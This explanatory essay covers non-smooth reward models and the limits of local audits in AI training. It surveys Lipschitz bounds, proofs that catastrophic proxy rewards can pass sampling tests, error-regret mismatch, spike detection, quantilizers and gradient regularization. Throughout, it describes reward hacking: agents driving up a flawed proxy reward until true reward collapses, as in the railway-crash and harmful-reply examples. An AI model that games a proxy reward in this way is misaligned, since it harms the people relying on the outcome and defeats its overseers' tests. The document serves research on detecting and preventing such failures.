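# Non-smooth reward and choice functions in AI agents, and what local audits can tell about them

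## Smoothness, kinks and what a local audit sees

An AI agent built by machine learning acts on functions fitted to data. A reward model scores an outcome or a reply in a conversation. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to the probabilities of its possible actions. The overall shape of these functions is hard to work out from the millions or billions of numbers that define them, so people run local audits, in which they check a function's outputs or slopes at or near a limited number of inputs. They often want to make global claims, which cover every input in a stated domain, such as the claim that a reward model never scores a dangerous reply above a safe one. Whether local tests can support a global claim depends on what the function can do between the tested points.

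### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two replies is better than to give either one a mark. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

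P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the formula. Engineers often build the reward model from a finished language model by replacing its final output layer with a part that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, that part would work from a list of 4,096 numbers summarising the prompt and the reply.

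The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It recommends checking the model's accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration, and its effect on later behaviour. The comparisons also determine the function only near the replies that annotators read.

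The score used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that people have in mind. An agent that scores highly on the proxy but does badly on the true reward is reward hacking.

### From scores to choices

A reward function ranks options, while a choice function selects one option from each set offered, for example the one with the highest reward. The two are closely related. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a reward to comparisons amounts to estimating a choice model of the annotators who made them.

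A policy can change far more abruptly than the reward behind it. Training usually pushes a language model towards high reward while penalising it, with some weight τ, for drifting from its starting point. If two replies A and B were equally likely at the start, the best policy picks A over B with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ). With τ = 0.05, raising the reward difference from −0.1 to 0.1 raises that probability from 12% to 88%. As τ shrinks towards zero, the change approaches a jump from 0 to 1.

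### Continuity, slope and kinks

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input keep the change in the output below any chosen size. At a jump, the function is not continuous, and its output changes abruptly. At a kink, the function is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. A flat region is a set of inputs over which the output is constant.

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, or equivalently the smallest L for which

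|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs. Taken over all inputs the constant is global, and taken over a neighbourhood it is local.

A function of one variable is enough to show all of this. Let x measure how much detail a reply gives beyond some minimum, and let the reward be

r(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The reward is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, with kinks at 0 and 1. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, but its local constant between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5 is 0.

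An agent choosing between this reply and a standard one worth 0.5 switches at x = 0.5, in the middle of the ramp, where the reward has neither a kink nor a jump. Image classifiers behave the same way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier's scores vary continuously but the winning class changes abruptly at a boundary, so no classifier with more than one answer has a finite Lipschitz constant.

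The function r is also a very small ReLU network. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, passing z through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which simplifies to one linear function plus a constant. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) obtain the linear function by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together after setting to zero the columns that belong to inactive units. Each on-off pattern that occurs marks out a linear region, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the number of regions as a measure of a network's complexity. The pieces meet without a jump because a unit's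 output is exactly 0 when it switches.

An auditor who tests r within 0.5 of x = 2 finds a reward of 1 everywhere and may conclude that x does not matter. That is correct for the tested interval and wrong for the function, which rises from 0 to 1 further to the left. Three more units make matters worse. Add to r the term

10[max(0, x − 3) − 2 max(0, x − 3.1) + max(0, x − 3.2)].

This is a spike that begins at x = 3, reaches height 1 at x = 3.1 and ends at x = 3.2. The enlarged network has five units and six linear regions.

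| Range of x | Units on | Reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 3.1 | 3 | 10x − 29 | 10 |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 4 | 33 − 10x | −10 |
| above 3.2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The test around x = 2 gives the same result as before. The spike raises the average reward over the range from 0 to 10 only from 0.95 to 0.96, but it doubles the maximum, from 1 to 2. A training process that searches for high scores is therefore likely to end up at 3.1.

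The spike raises the global Lipschitz constant from 1 to 10, the steepest slope in the table. Such a table is impractical for a large network, and Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. The slope at any single point gives a lower bound, which is 0 at x = 2. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. For the five-unit network that product is about 55, more than five times the true value, and Brau and colleagues describe such estimates as typically far too pessimistic.

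Language models relate the words of a text to one another through self-attention, which in its standard form has no finite global Lipschitz constant, according to Luo (2025) in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. Bounds exist for limited sets of inputs, but they grow with the length of the text.

### Three kinds of local audit

The simplest audit samples inputs and records the outputs. It needs only black-box access, the ability to query the system. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is one example. Sifakis (2026) stresses in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a failed test refutes a global claim, but no finite number of passes proves one. Testing the spiked reward at every whole number from 0 to 10 gives 0 once and 1 ten times, and misses the spike.

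A known Lipschitz constant would let an auditor bound the reward at untested points. If the constant were 1, the single result r(2.5) = 1 would rule out the spike, because the point 3.1 is 0.6 away and the reward there could be at most 1.6, below the spike's value of 2. With a constant of 10, the reward at 3.1 could be as high as 7, so the same result would rule out very little. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses this principle to derive an error bound that grows with the distance to the nearest data point. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, analysed in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021), uses the same kind of reasoning to certify a function's maximum from point evaluations. Both methods require the constant in advance, but ordinary training produces a network whose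 constant is unknown.

Other assumptions can also extend an audit's findings to points it did not test. If the reward never fell as x rose, a value of 1 at both x = 2 and x = 10 would mean it was 1 everywhere in between. Testers of self-driving cars make a similar assumption when they expect a car that handles a critical situation to handle a milder one. Sifakis reports that AI driving agents do not consistently do this in simulations.

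An auditor can also make a weaker, statistical claim about how often the function goes wrong on inputs like those sampled. The claim holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Training a policy against the reward undermines that condition, because it moves the policy's outputs towards high scores. The spike covers 2% of the range from 0 to 10, and a narrower spike would take more samples to find.

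A second kind of audit changes one input slightly and checks whether the output changes. *reWordBench* (2025) does this to reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 transformations, which are designed to preserve meaning. They include paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and converting it to speech and back, though the last may alter the meaning a little. The results show that reward models, like many earlier language systems, are sensitive to changes that should not matter.

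A clean result from a local audit supports only a narrow claim. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) call a classifier locally robust at an input if every input within a distance ε gets the same class, and they note that this does not guarantee robustness at any other input. A perturbation test establishes even less, because it tries only some points in the neighbourhood. On the spiked reward, for example, a test around x = 3 could try 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and get 1 each time. To reach a global claim, the auditor would have to verify the whole of each neighbourhood and cover the domain with neighbourhoods. Ten intervals of length 1 cover the range from 0 to 10, but with 4,096 coordinates instead of one, the same grid has 10^4096 boxes.

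Requiring local robustness at every input is also too strict, because any classifier with a boundary fails this near the boundary. The agent above, for example, chooses differently at x = 0.49 and x = 0.51. Athavale and colleagues therefore require local robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. A known Lipschitz constant helps here too, because dividing the lead of the chosen option by the constant gives a radius within which the choice cannot change. At x = 2 the reply beats the standard one by 0.5, so the radius is 0.5 for a constant of 1 and 0.05 for a constant of 10. Both are smaller than the actual distance to the nearest switch, which is 1.5.

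The third kind of audit examines slopes, or attributions, which divide the credit for an output among the features of the input. It normally needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate its weakness with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a slope-based attribution gives x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

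Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input. The attributions always sum to the difference between the outputs at those two inputs. From 0 to 2, this gives x the correct credit of 1. From 0 to 4 on the spiked reward, it also gives 1, because the climb to 3.1 and the descent after it cancel.

Another remedy is to include curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, because the slope can be zero at a point where a larger step still changes the output. Curvature would not help at x = 2, because it is also zero there, as it is inside every linear region. Slopes at a few points can support a global claim only if the function is linear throughout or the auditor has a bound on how fast its slope can change.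 If the slope changes by at most β per unit of input, a prediction made from the slope at one point is off by at most βh²/2 at distance h, but no finite β holds across a kink.

### How much harm a kink does

Kinks thus directly upset only the audit that reads slopes, and they matter little for the others. A sawtooth with thousands of kinks, slopes of 1 and −1 and teeth 0.001 high stays within 0.001 of a flat line. Replacing the spike with a cosine-shaped bump of the same height and width removes all three of its kinks, but the test around x = 2 misses the bump as it missed the spike. The bump's steepest slope is also greater, at about 15.7 against 10 for the spike. An audit is limited by how much the function can change between tested points, and having no kinks does not bound that change.

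A steep rise alone does not show an error, since people may care a great deal about a small difference. To show one, we must also assume a limit on how steep the true reward can be. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the true reward has a limited Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 1, the true rewards at x = 3 and x = 3.1 differ by at most 0.1. The spiked proxy's rewards at those points differ by 1, so it misjudges the difference by at least 0.9.

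Applying the argument to text requires a measure of distance between replies, which Ackermann and colleagues concede is difficult to define. Inserting the word "not" changes a reply by three letters and can reverse its meaning. A good reward model has to be steep there if distance is measured by spelling, but not necessarily if it is measured by meaning.

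## A reward function with one narrow spike

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) examines what happens when a powerful agent optimizes a reward function with a narrow spike, like the one at x = 3.1 above. In the paper's model, people place a value f(x), the true reward, on every possible state x of the world, and training gives the agent a proxy reward g. The researchers who train the agent cannot make g equal to f, but they can test how often the two disagree, and they release the agent if disagreement is rare enough. The theorems show which harmful proxies can pass this test.

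### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

An optimizer, in this model, is a rule that takes a proxy g, a starting distribution p over states, and a number k for optimizing power. It returns a new distribution over states and must meet four conditions:

- At k = 0 the distribution is still p.
- The expected proxy reward never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose proxy reward is close to the highest possible.
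- The expected proxy reward approaches that highest value.

The last two conditions are equivalent when rewards are bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite set of states gives state x the probability

p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y)), with the sum running over all states y.

If two states start out equally likely and one has a proxy reward 0.1 higher, that state becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at k = 10 and about 22,000 times as likely at k = 100.

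A proxy is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls towards its lowest possible value as k grows, for every optimizer and starting distribution. Cross and colleagues also define a partial version, in which the expected true reward ends up at or below η. Both definitions are hard to meet because they cover every optimizer, and many dangerous proxies are not catastrophic in this sense. For example, a proxy that gives its top score to one terrible state and one excellent state is not catastrophic, because some optimizers would settle on the excellent one.

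### One wrong state in four

The first theorem concerns a world with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1. The test requires f and g to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues illustrate it with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. One turn causes a delay, and two cause a crash.

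| Setting of the switches | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, so it passes any test with β of 1/4 or more, but an agent that optimizes it strongly enough will crash the trains.

In general, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, provided that no state has a true reward of exactly 1 and the true reward is not the same everywhere. A smaller β would not allow even one error. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million, and the researchers would in effect have to check every setting.

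Catastrophe is easier to rule out if people regard some states as perfect, with a true reward of 1. A catastrophic proxy must underrate all of these states, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on one of them. It must also overrate a worst state. When f takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If half the states were perfect, a test that allowed errors on half of all states would still exclude catastrophe.

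### A spike in a continuous world

The second theorem replaces the list of states with a continuous world, in which n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state. The true reward and the proxy are both continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy passes the test if, for a state drawn from a sampling distribution, the chance that it differs from the true reward by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true reward, and for all α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes.

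The proof builds the proxy from the true reward f. It first trims the extremes of f by at most α/2 to keep its values away from 0 and 1. It then picks a worst state b, where f(b) = 0, and adds a cone-shaped spike that rises to 1 there. A second, downward spike elsewhere ensures that the proxy still reaches 0. Outside the spikes, the proxy differs from f by less than α, and the spikes can be thin enough to take up less than β of the sampling distribution. The proxy's only maximum is now at b, so every optimizer ends up there.

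In a one-dimensional example, let the true reward be f(x) = x. A proxy passes the test if it differs from f by more than 0.1 on less than 1% of the line. The proxy below passes because it differs by that much only inside two spikes, which together cover 0.8% of the line.

| Range of x | Proxy reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.004 | falls from 1 to 0.05 |
| 0.004 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | x |
| 0.95 to 0.996 | 0.95 |
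| 0.996 to 1 | falls from 0.95 to 0 |

Applying the Boltzmann optimizer to this proxy, with all states equally likely at the start, gives these averages:

| Optimizing power k | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Expected true reward | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

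Up to about k = 50, optimizing the proxy works almost as well as optimizing the true reward. After that, the true reward collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising slowly, so someone who watched only the proxy reward would see steady improvement.

About 400 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting one of these two spikes. The theorem still holds, because for any stricter test a proxy with thinner spikes can pass. It assumes that the sampling distribution spreads its probability over the world rather than concentrating it on single points. If f had a single worst state and the researchers tested exactly that state, no fully catastrophic proxy could pass. But they would need to know which state to test, and proxies that lead to a state almost as bad would still pass.

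### Adding a limit on steepness

The theorem places no limit on how steep a proxy may be. Such a limit would change the conclusion, as a short calculation shows that is not in the paper. Suppose that f and g both have Lipschitz constant L, where the distance between two states is their largest difference in any one coordinate. A move of distance d changes each function by at most Ld, so it changes the gap between them by at most 2Ld. If the gap is h at one point, it is at least h/2 everywhere within a distance of h/(4L). Those points form a cube with sides of length h/(2L), provided the whole cube fits inside the world.

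A uniformly random test lands in the cube with probability (h/(2L))^n. A catastrophic proxy has a gap of h = 1 at its peak, since g is 1 there and f must be 0. With L = 5, the cube has sides of 0.1. In 2 dimensions, it fills 1% of the world, and about 300 tests find it with 95% probability. In 10 dimensions, it fills one part in 10 billion, and finding it with the same probability takes about 3 × 10^10 tests.

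The figures depend on what counts as finding the error and on where the peak sits. If any gap counts, the cube's sides double to 0.2 and the 10-dimensional figure drops to about 29 million. If the peak sits in a corner of the world, only a cube with sides of 0.05 fits, and the original figure rises about a thousandfold. In every case, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a limit on steepness, random testing can therefore rule out catastrophic proxies, but only in worlds with few dimensions.

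In many dimensions, a spike doesn't have to be steep. The one-dimensional spike above had a slope of about 238. In 10 dimensions, a cone of radius 0.4 around the centre can rise to 1 with a slope of no more than 2.5. The cone reaches four-fifths of the way from the centre to each face of the world, yet it fills less than 0.03% of the volume.

A limit on the largest disagreement anywhere would give a much stronger guarantee. If g were never more than 0.05 away from f, then at the proxy's highest point, where g is 1, the true reward would be at least 0.95. In a companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cross agrees that such a limit filters out the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because a change in one small place can greatly change the largest disagreement. The field of property testing studies how many questions it takes to check global properties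 like this one.

A reward function without spikes can still cause harm. The third theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* covers proxies that increase with everything people care about but weigh it differently than people do. Suppose that the true reward is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the world allows any non-negative a and b that add up to at most 1. The agent chooses a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a true reward of 1, although a = 1 and b = 0 would give 2. In general, such a proxy can lead the agent to the worst of the states in which no good thing can increase without another decreasing. Local audits work better here than with the spike, because both functions in the example are linear and comparing their slopes at any single point reveals the error.

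### Would training produce a spike?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they stress that the proof doesn't show how often training would produce one. They call the spiked construction "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test will be well aligned.

Research on neural networks offers some support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that the usual ways of building and training networks strongly favour simple, compressible functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes one such study, in which Mingard and colleagues drew the weights of a ReLU network at random from several distributions and looked at which functions of zeros and ones the network computed. Every distribution favoured simple functions.

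This tendency is difficult to turn into a probability of catastrophe. A natural approach is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to functions that shorter computer programs can produce, but program length depends on the programming language. The spiked proxy gets a probability of at least one half in a language where the one-digit program "0" produces it, and almost none in a language where every program for it needs a thousand extra digits. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post by the same group, reports that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. Cross suggests choosing a language in which the functions with short programs are also the simple ones for a real learning algorithm. A simplicity prior may not exclude the spike anyway, because a program that computes f needs only a short addition to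 raise the value at f's lowest point.

Katja Grace raises a different doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. People often illustrate the danger with a hand-written list of values that omits something vital, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system also models faces imperfectly, but most of the time it produces something much more like a face. Learned values might likewise be closer to the intended ones than hand-written values are. The weak point is that the system does well only most of the time. A strong optimizer searches for the exceptions, and researchers have measured sharp peaks in real reward models.

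### Low training error, high regret

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. The paper calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

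Fluri and colleagues first show that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data. How low the error must be depends on the rarest case in the data. Suppose that one kind of harmful reply makes up a millionth of the training data and that rewards run from 0 to 1. A reward model could score those replies 1 instead of 0 and add only a millionth to its average error. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests but whose reward model favours harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

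Collecting different data may not help. If there are a thousand harmful styles of reply that do not overlap, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the data, however the developers collect it. Fluri and colleagues prove that when there are enough non-overlapping bad policies, no distribution of data is safe for a given error and regret.

They obtain a similar result for language models trained with the usual drift penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply with probability one in a million, and the penalty again has weight τ = 0.05. If the reward model scores all other replies equally but overrates this one by 0.69, the best policy under the penalty gives the harmful reply half the time. Because the reply is rare, the penalty for choosing it is larger, but the error is also less likely to show up in training.

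*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a related lower bound. For every method of learning rewards, there is some permitted true reward under which the regret is at least of order √(Cε) plus a term that shrinks with more data. Here ε is the error of the best available approximation, and C reflects how poorly the data cover what a policy might do.

These are all worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much such mismatches explain failures in practice.

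### Detecting spikes by their steepness

No method can recover the true reward if there are no limits on how the agent's observed reward can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this by pairing each possible true reward R with its opposite, 1 − R. A suitable corruption makes the two look identical to the agent, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. Doing better requires an assumption about how the observed reward can go wrong.

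*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward is smooth and the corruption is spiky. Its method needs a distance between states such that the true rewards of any two states differ by at most that distance (a Lipschitz constant of at most 1). If two states' observed rewards differ by more, at least one of the states is corrupted. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate this limit, then marks them as corrupted in that order, worst first, until it reaches one that doesn't violate the limit with any unmarked state.

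A test of the idea used a five-by-five grid. The goal, in one corner, was worth 10, and rewards fell with distance from it. Two other corners showed a reward of 11, although their true reward was 6. Each of these corners violated the limit with eight other cells, while no uncorrupted cell did so with more than two, so the ranking put the corrupted cells first. An agent that relied on the observed rewards went to a corrupted corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. An agent with the detection algorithm collected 64, the best possible. It needed 57,000 episodes of training, compared with 31,410 for an agent with access to the true rewards.

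The method examines the states that the agent visits in training. A spike attracts the agent, so the method does not depend on random tests hitting the spike. But it needs the right distance, and Mancuso and colleagues leave learning one from data to future work. It also requires every corrupted state to violate the limit more than any clean state does.

The railway junction breaks these assumptions. If the distance between two settings depends on how many switches differ, the limit must allow a change of at least 0.7 per switch, because moving from "only train 2 turns" to the crash changes one switch and lowers the true reward by 0.7. The false score of 1.0 for the crash is within that limit, since it differs from its neighbours' scores by only 0.3 and 0.6. The algorithm would not detect the error because the proxy is smoother than the true reward. It would also miss the broad cone in 10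 dimensions if the true reward could be as steep as the cone.

### Optimizing less

In the one-dimensional example, the proxy did harm only under strong optimization. The same pattern can appear in best-of-N sampling, where a language model generates N replies and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward rises and then collapses as N grows. The paper proposes stopping near the peak, but finding the peak requires some samples of the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual replies, because the reward model may be accurate only on typical ones.

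A quantilizer limits optimization more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximize (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper: "Quantilizers"*, 2015). The designer chooses a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

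No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. So the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, for any non-negative cost function. In the one-dimensional example, with a uniform base distribution, quantilizers with q = 0.1 and q = 0.01 achieve expected true rewards of 0.94 and 0.95. The expected true reward falls to 0.77 at q = 0.001, and it is practically zero at q = 0.0001 because the whole top fraction lies inside the spike.

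Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for agents that choose at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupted, such an agent loses at most about 0.06 of the true reward per step on average. The proof assumes that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that many states have high true reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the approach to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks how a designer would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The one-dimensional example has the same difficulty, because a safe q depends on the width of a spike that nobody has found.

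Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it fell over. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations that ranked highly on the proxy, and they achieved more true reward than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and on a pinball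 game, the only one of the three tasks for which the theory offered a guarantee.

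## Sharp peaks in the reward models that train language models

Quantilizers limit how strongly an agent optimizes its proxy reward. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues instead propose letting the model optimize freely while steering it away from narrow peaks. They argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy, and that slopes measured during training can reveal these peaks. Their experiments concern errors that models actually reached during training, while the spike theorem proves only that harmful peaks can exist.

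### Climbing the reward

In this kind of training, a language model writes several replies to a prompt. A reward model, a fixed rule or a second language model acting as judge then scores each reply. A reply's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the replies to that prompt, so scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 give advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2. Training adjusts the first language model's parameters (its weights) to make replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The adjustment follows the policy gradient, the slope of the expected proxy reward with respect to the parameters. The gradient's length, called the gradient norm, measures how steep that slope is.

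The usual safeguard is the drift penalty, also called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It subtracts from a reply's reward the amount

τ · log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)),

where π₀ is the reply's probability under the starting model and π its probability now. With τ = 0.05, a reply that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.35. Annotators usually compare replies from the starting model, so the reward model should be most accurate for replies like those.

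The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also points out that a proxy can be badly wrong even near the starting model. A small shift in probabilities may then be enough to exploit the error.

### From a flat optimum to fewer errors

Ackermann and colleagues support their proposal with a three-step argument about a policy with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, rather than one that writes text.

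An optimum is flat if no parameter change of size ℰ or less lowers the expected proxy reward by more than L̂. Earlier research on neural networks found that penalizing the gradient norm leads training towards flat optima.

The second step turns to actions. Call two actions a sharp pair if they lie within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Changing the parameters moves the policy's average action, so at a flat optimum the expected reward also falls by at most L̂ when that action moves by up to some distance D. The policy adds random noise Z to its average action, and β limits how fast the proxy's slope can change. The proxy's slope at the average action is then at most

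G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖,

where E‖Z‖ is the average size of the noise. If K/δ is greater than G, there are no sharp pairs within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/β of the average action. The policy therefore draws a sharp pair with probability at most 2·P(‖Z‖ > r).

Suppose the action is a single number, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, β = 10 and D = 0.1. A sharp pair is two actions within 0.1 of each other whose rewards differ by more than 0.3. If L̂ = 0.01, then r is 0.2, or four standard deviations, and at most about one pair in 8,000 is sharp. If L̂ = 0.1, the bound rises to about one in 18.

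The third step connects sharp pairs to errors. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy must exaggerate the difference in every sharp pair, as the spiked reward in the first section did between x = 3 and x = 3.1. Ackermann and colleagues measure the resulting error by the Bradley–Terry loss, the quantity that reward-model training minimizes. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual pick. Their Proposition 3.4 states:

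loss of the proxy − loss of the true reward ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair).

For that spike, with δ = 0.1, L = 1 and K just below 1, the factor in front of the probability is about 0.085. It can never exceed 0.5. If a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.0085, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing.

The whole argument rests on four assumptions:

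- The policy adds Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance to an average action.
- Small parameter changes can move the average action in every direction. (Formally, its Jacobian matrix has full row rank.)
- The proxy's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance between actions.
- The true reward has a finite Lipschitz constant L.

Proposition 3.4 needs only the last of these assumptions. The third assumption rules out kinks, so it fails for a reward model built as a ReLU network. The first fails for language models because they choose from a finite vocabulary, so Ackermann and colleagues use experiments for that case.

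Sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate, because Proposition 3.4 gives only a lower bound on the error. For example, the linear proxy a + 2b from the previous section is exactly as steep as the true reward 2a + b, yet an agent that optimizes it chooses badly.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization changes the goal of training from the expected proxy reward J to

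J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the policy gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact top of a smooth peak the gradient is zero, whether the peak is broad or narrow. But training uses a random sample of replies at each step, so it keeps moving around the top. At a distance of 0.01 from the top, a peak with curvature 1 has a slope of 0.01, while a peak with curvature 100 has a slope of 1. The penalty at that distance is 10,000 times larger on the narrow peak.

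The exact slope of the penalty depends on second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by computing the gradient g, moving the parameters slightly along g, and computing a second gradient g′ there. The difference (g′ − g), divided by the size of the step, shows how the slope changes in the uphill direction. They use the same replies for both gradients, so the method adds little time. In one mathematics experiment, the parameter update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per step.

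The paper also studies an indirect method, reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the starting model in its formula with the current model. Between resets, training continues after the reward has levelled off, because the gradient norm falls most at that stage. When Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, was trained to summarize Reddit posts, resets raised the share of its summaries that beat a human-written reference from 62% to 78%. A Pythia model almost three times as large reached only 69% without resets. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, resets made almost no difference.

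### Does sharpness track accuracy?

In the summarization task, the researchers used a larger reward model's preferences as the "true" ones, so they could check the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current replies. They estimated sharpness by adding 32 random perturbations to the parameters, one at a time, and recording the largest fall in expected proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell together.

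This pattern comes from one training run, and quantities can fall together during training for unrelated reasons. Another experiment gives better evidence because it directly varied the strength of gradient regularization. Stronger regularization led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss. At high strength, the loss fell below its initial value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets.

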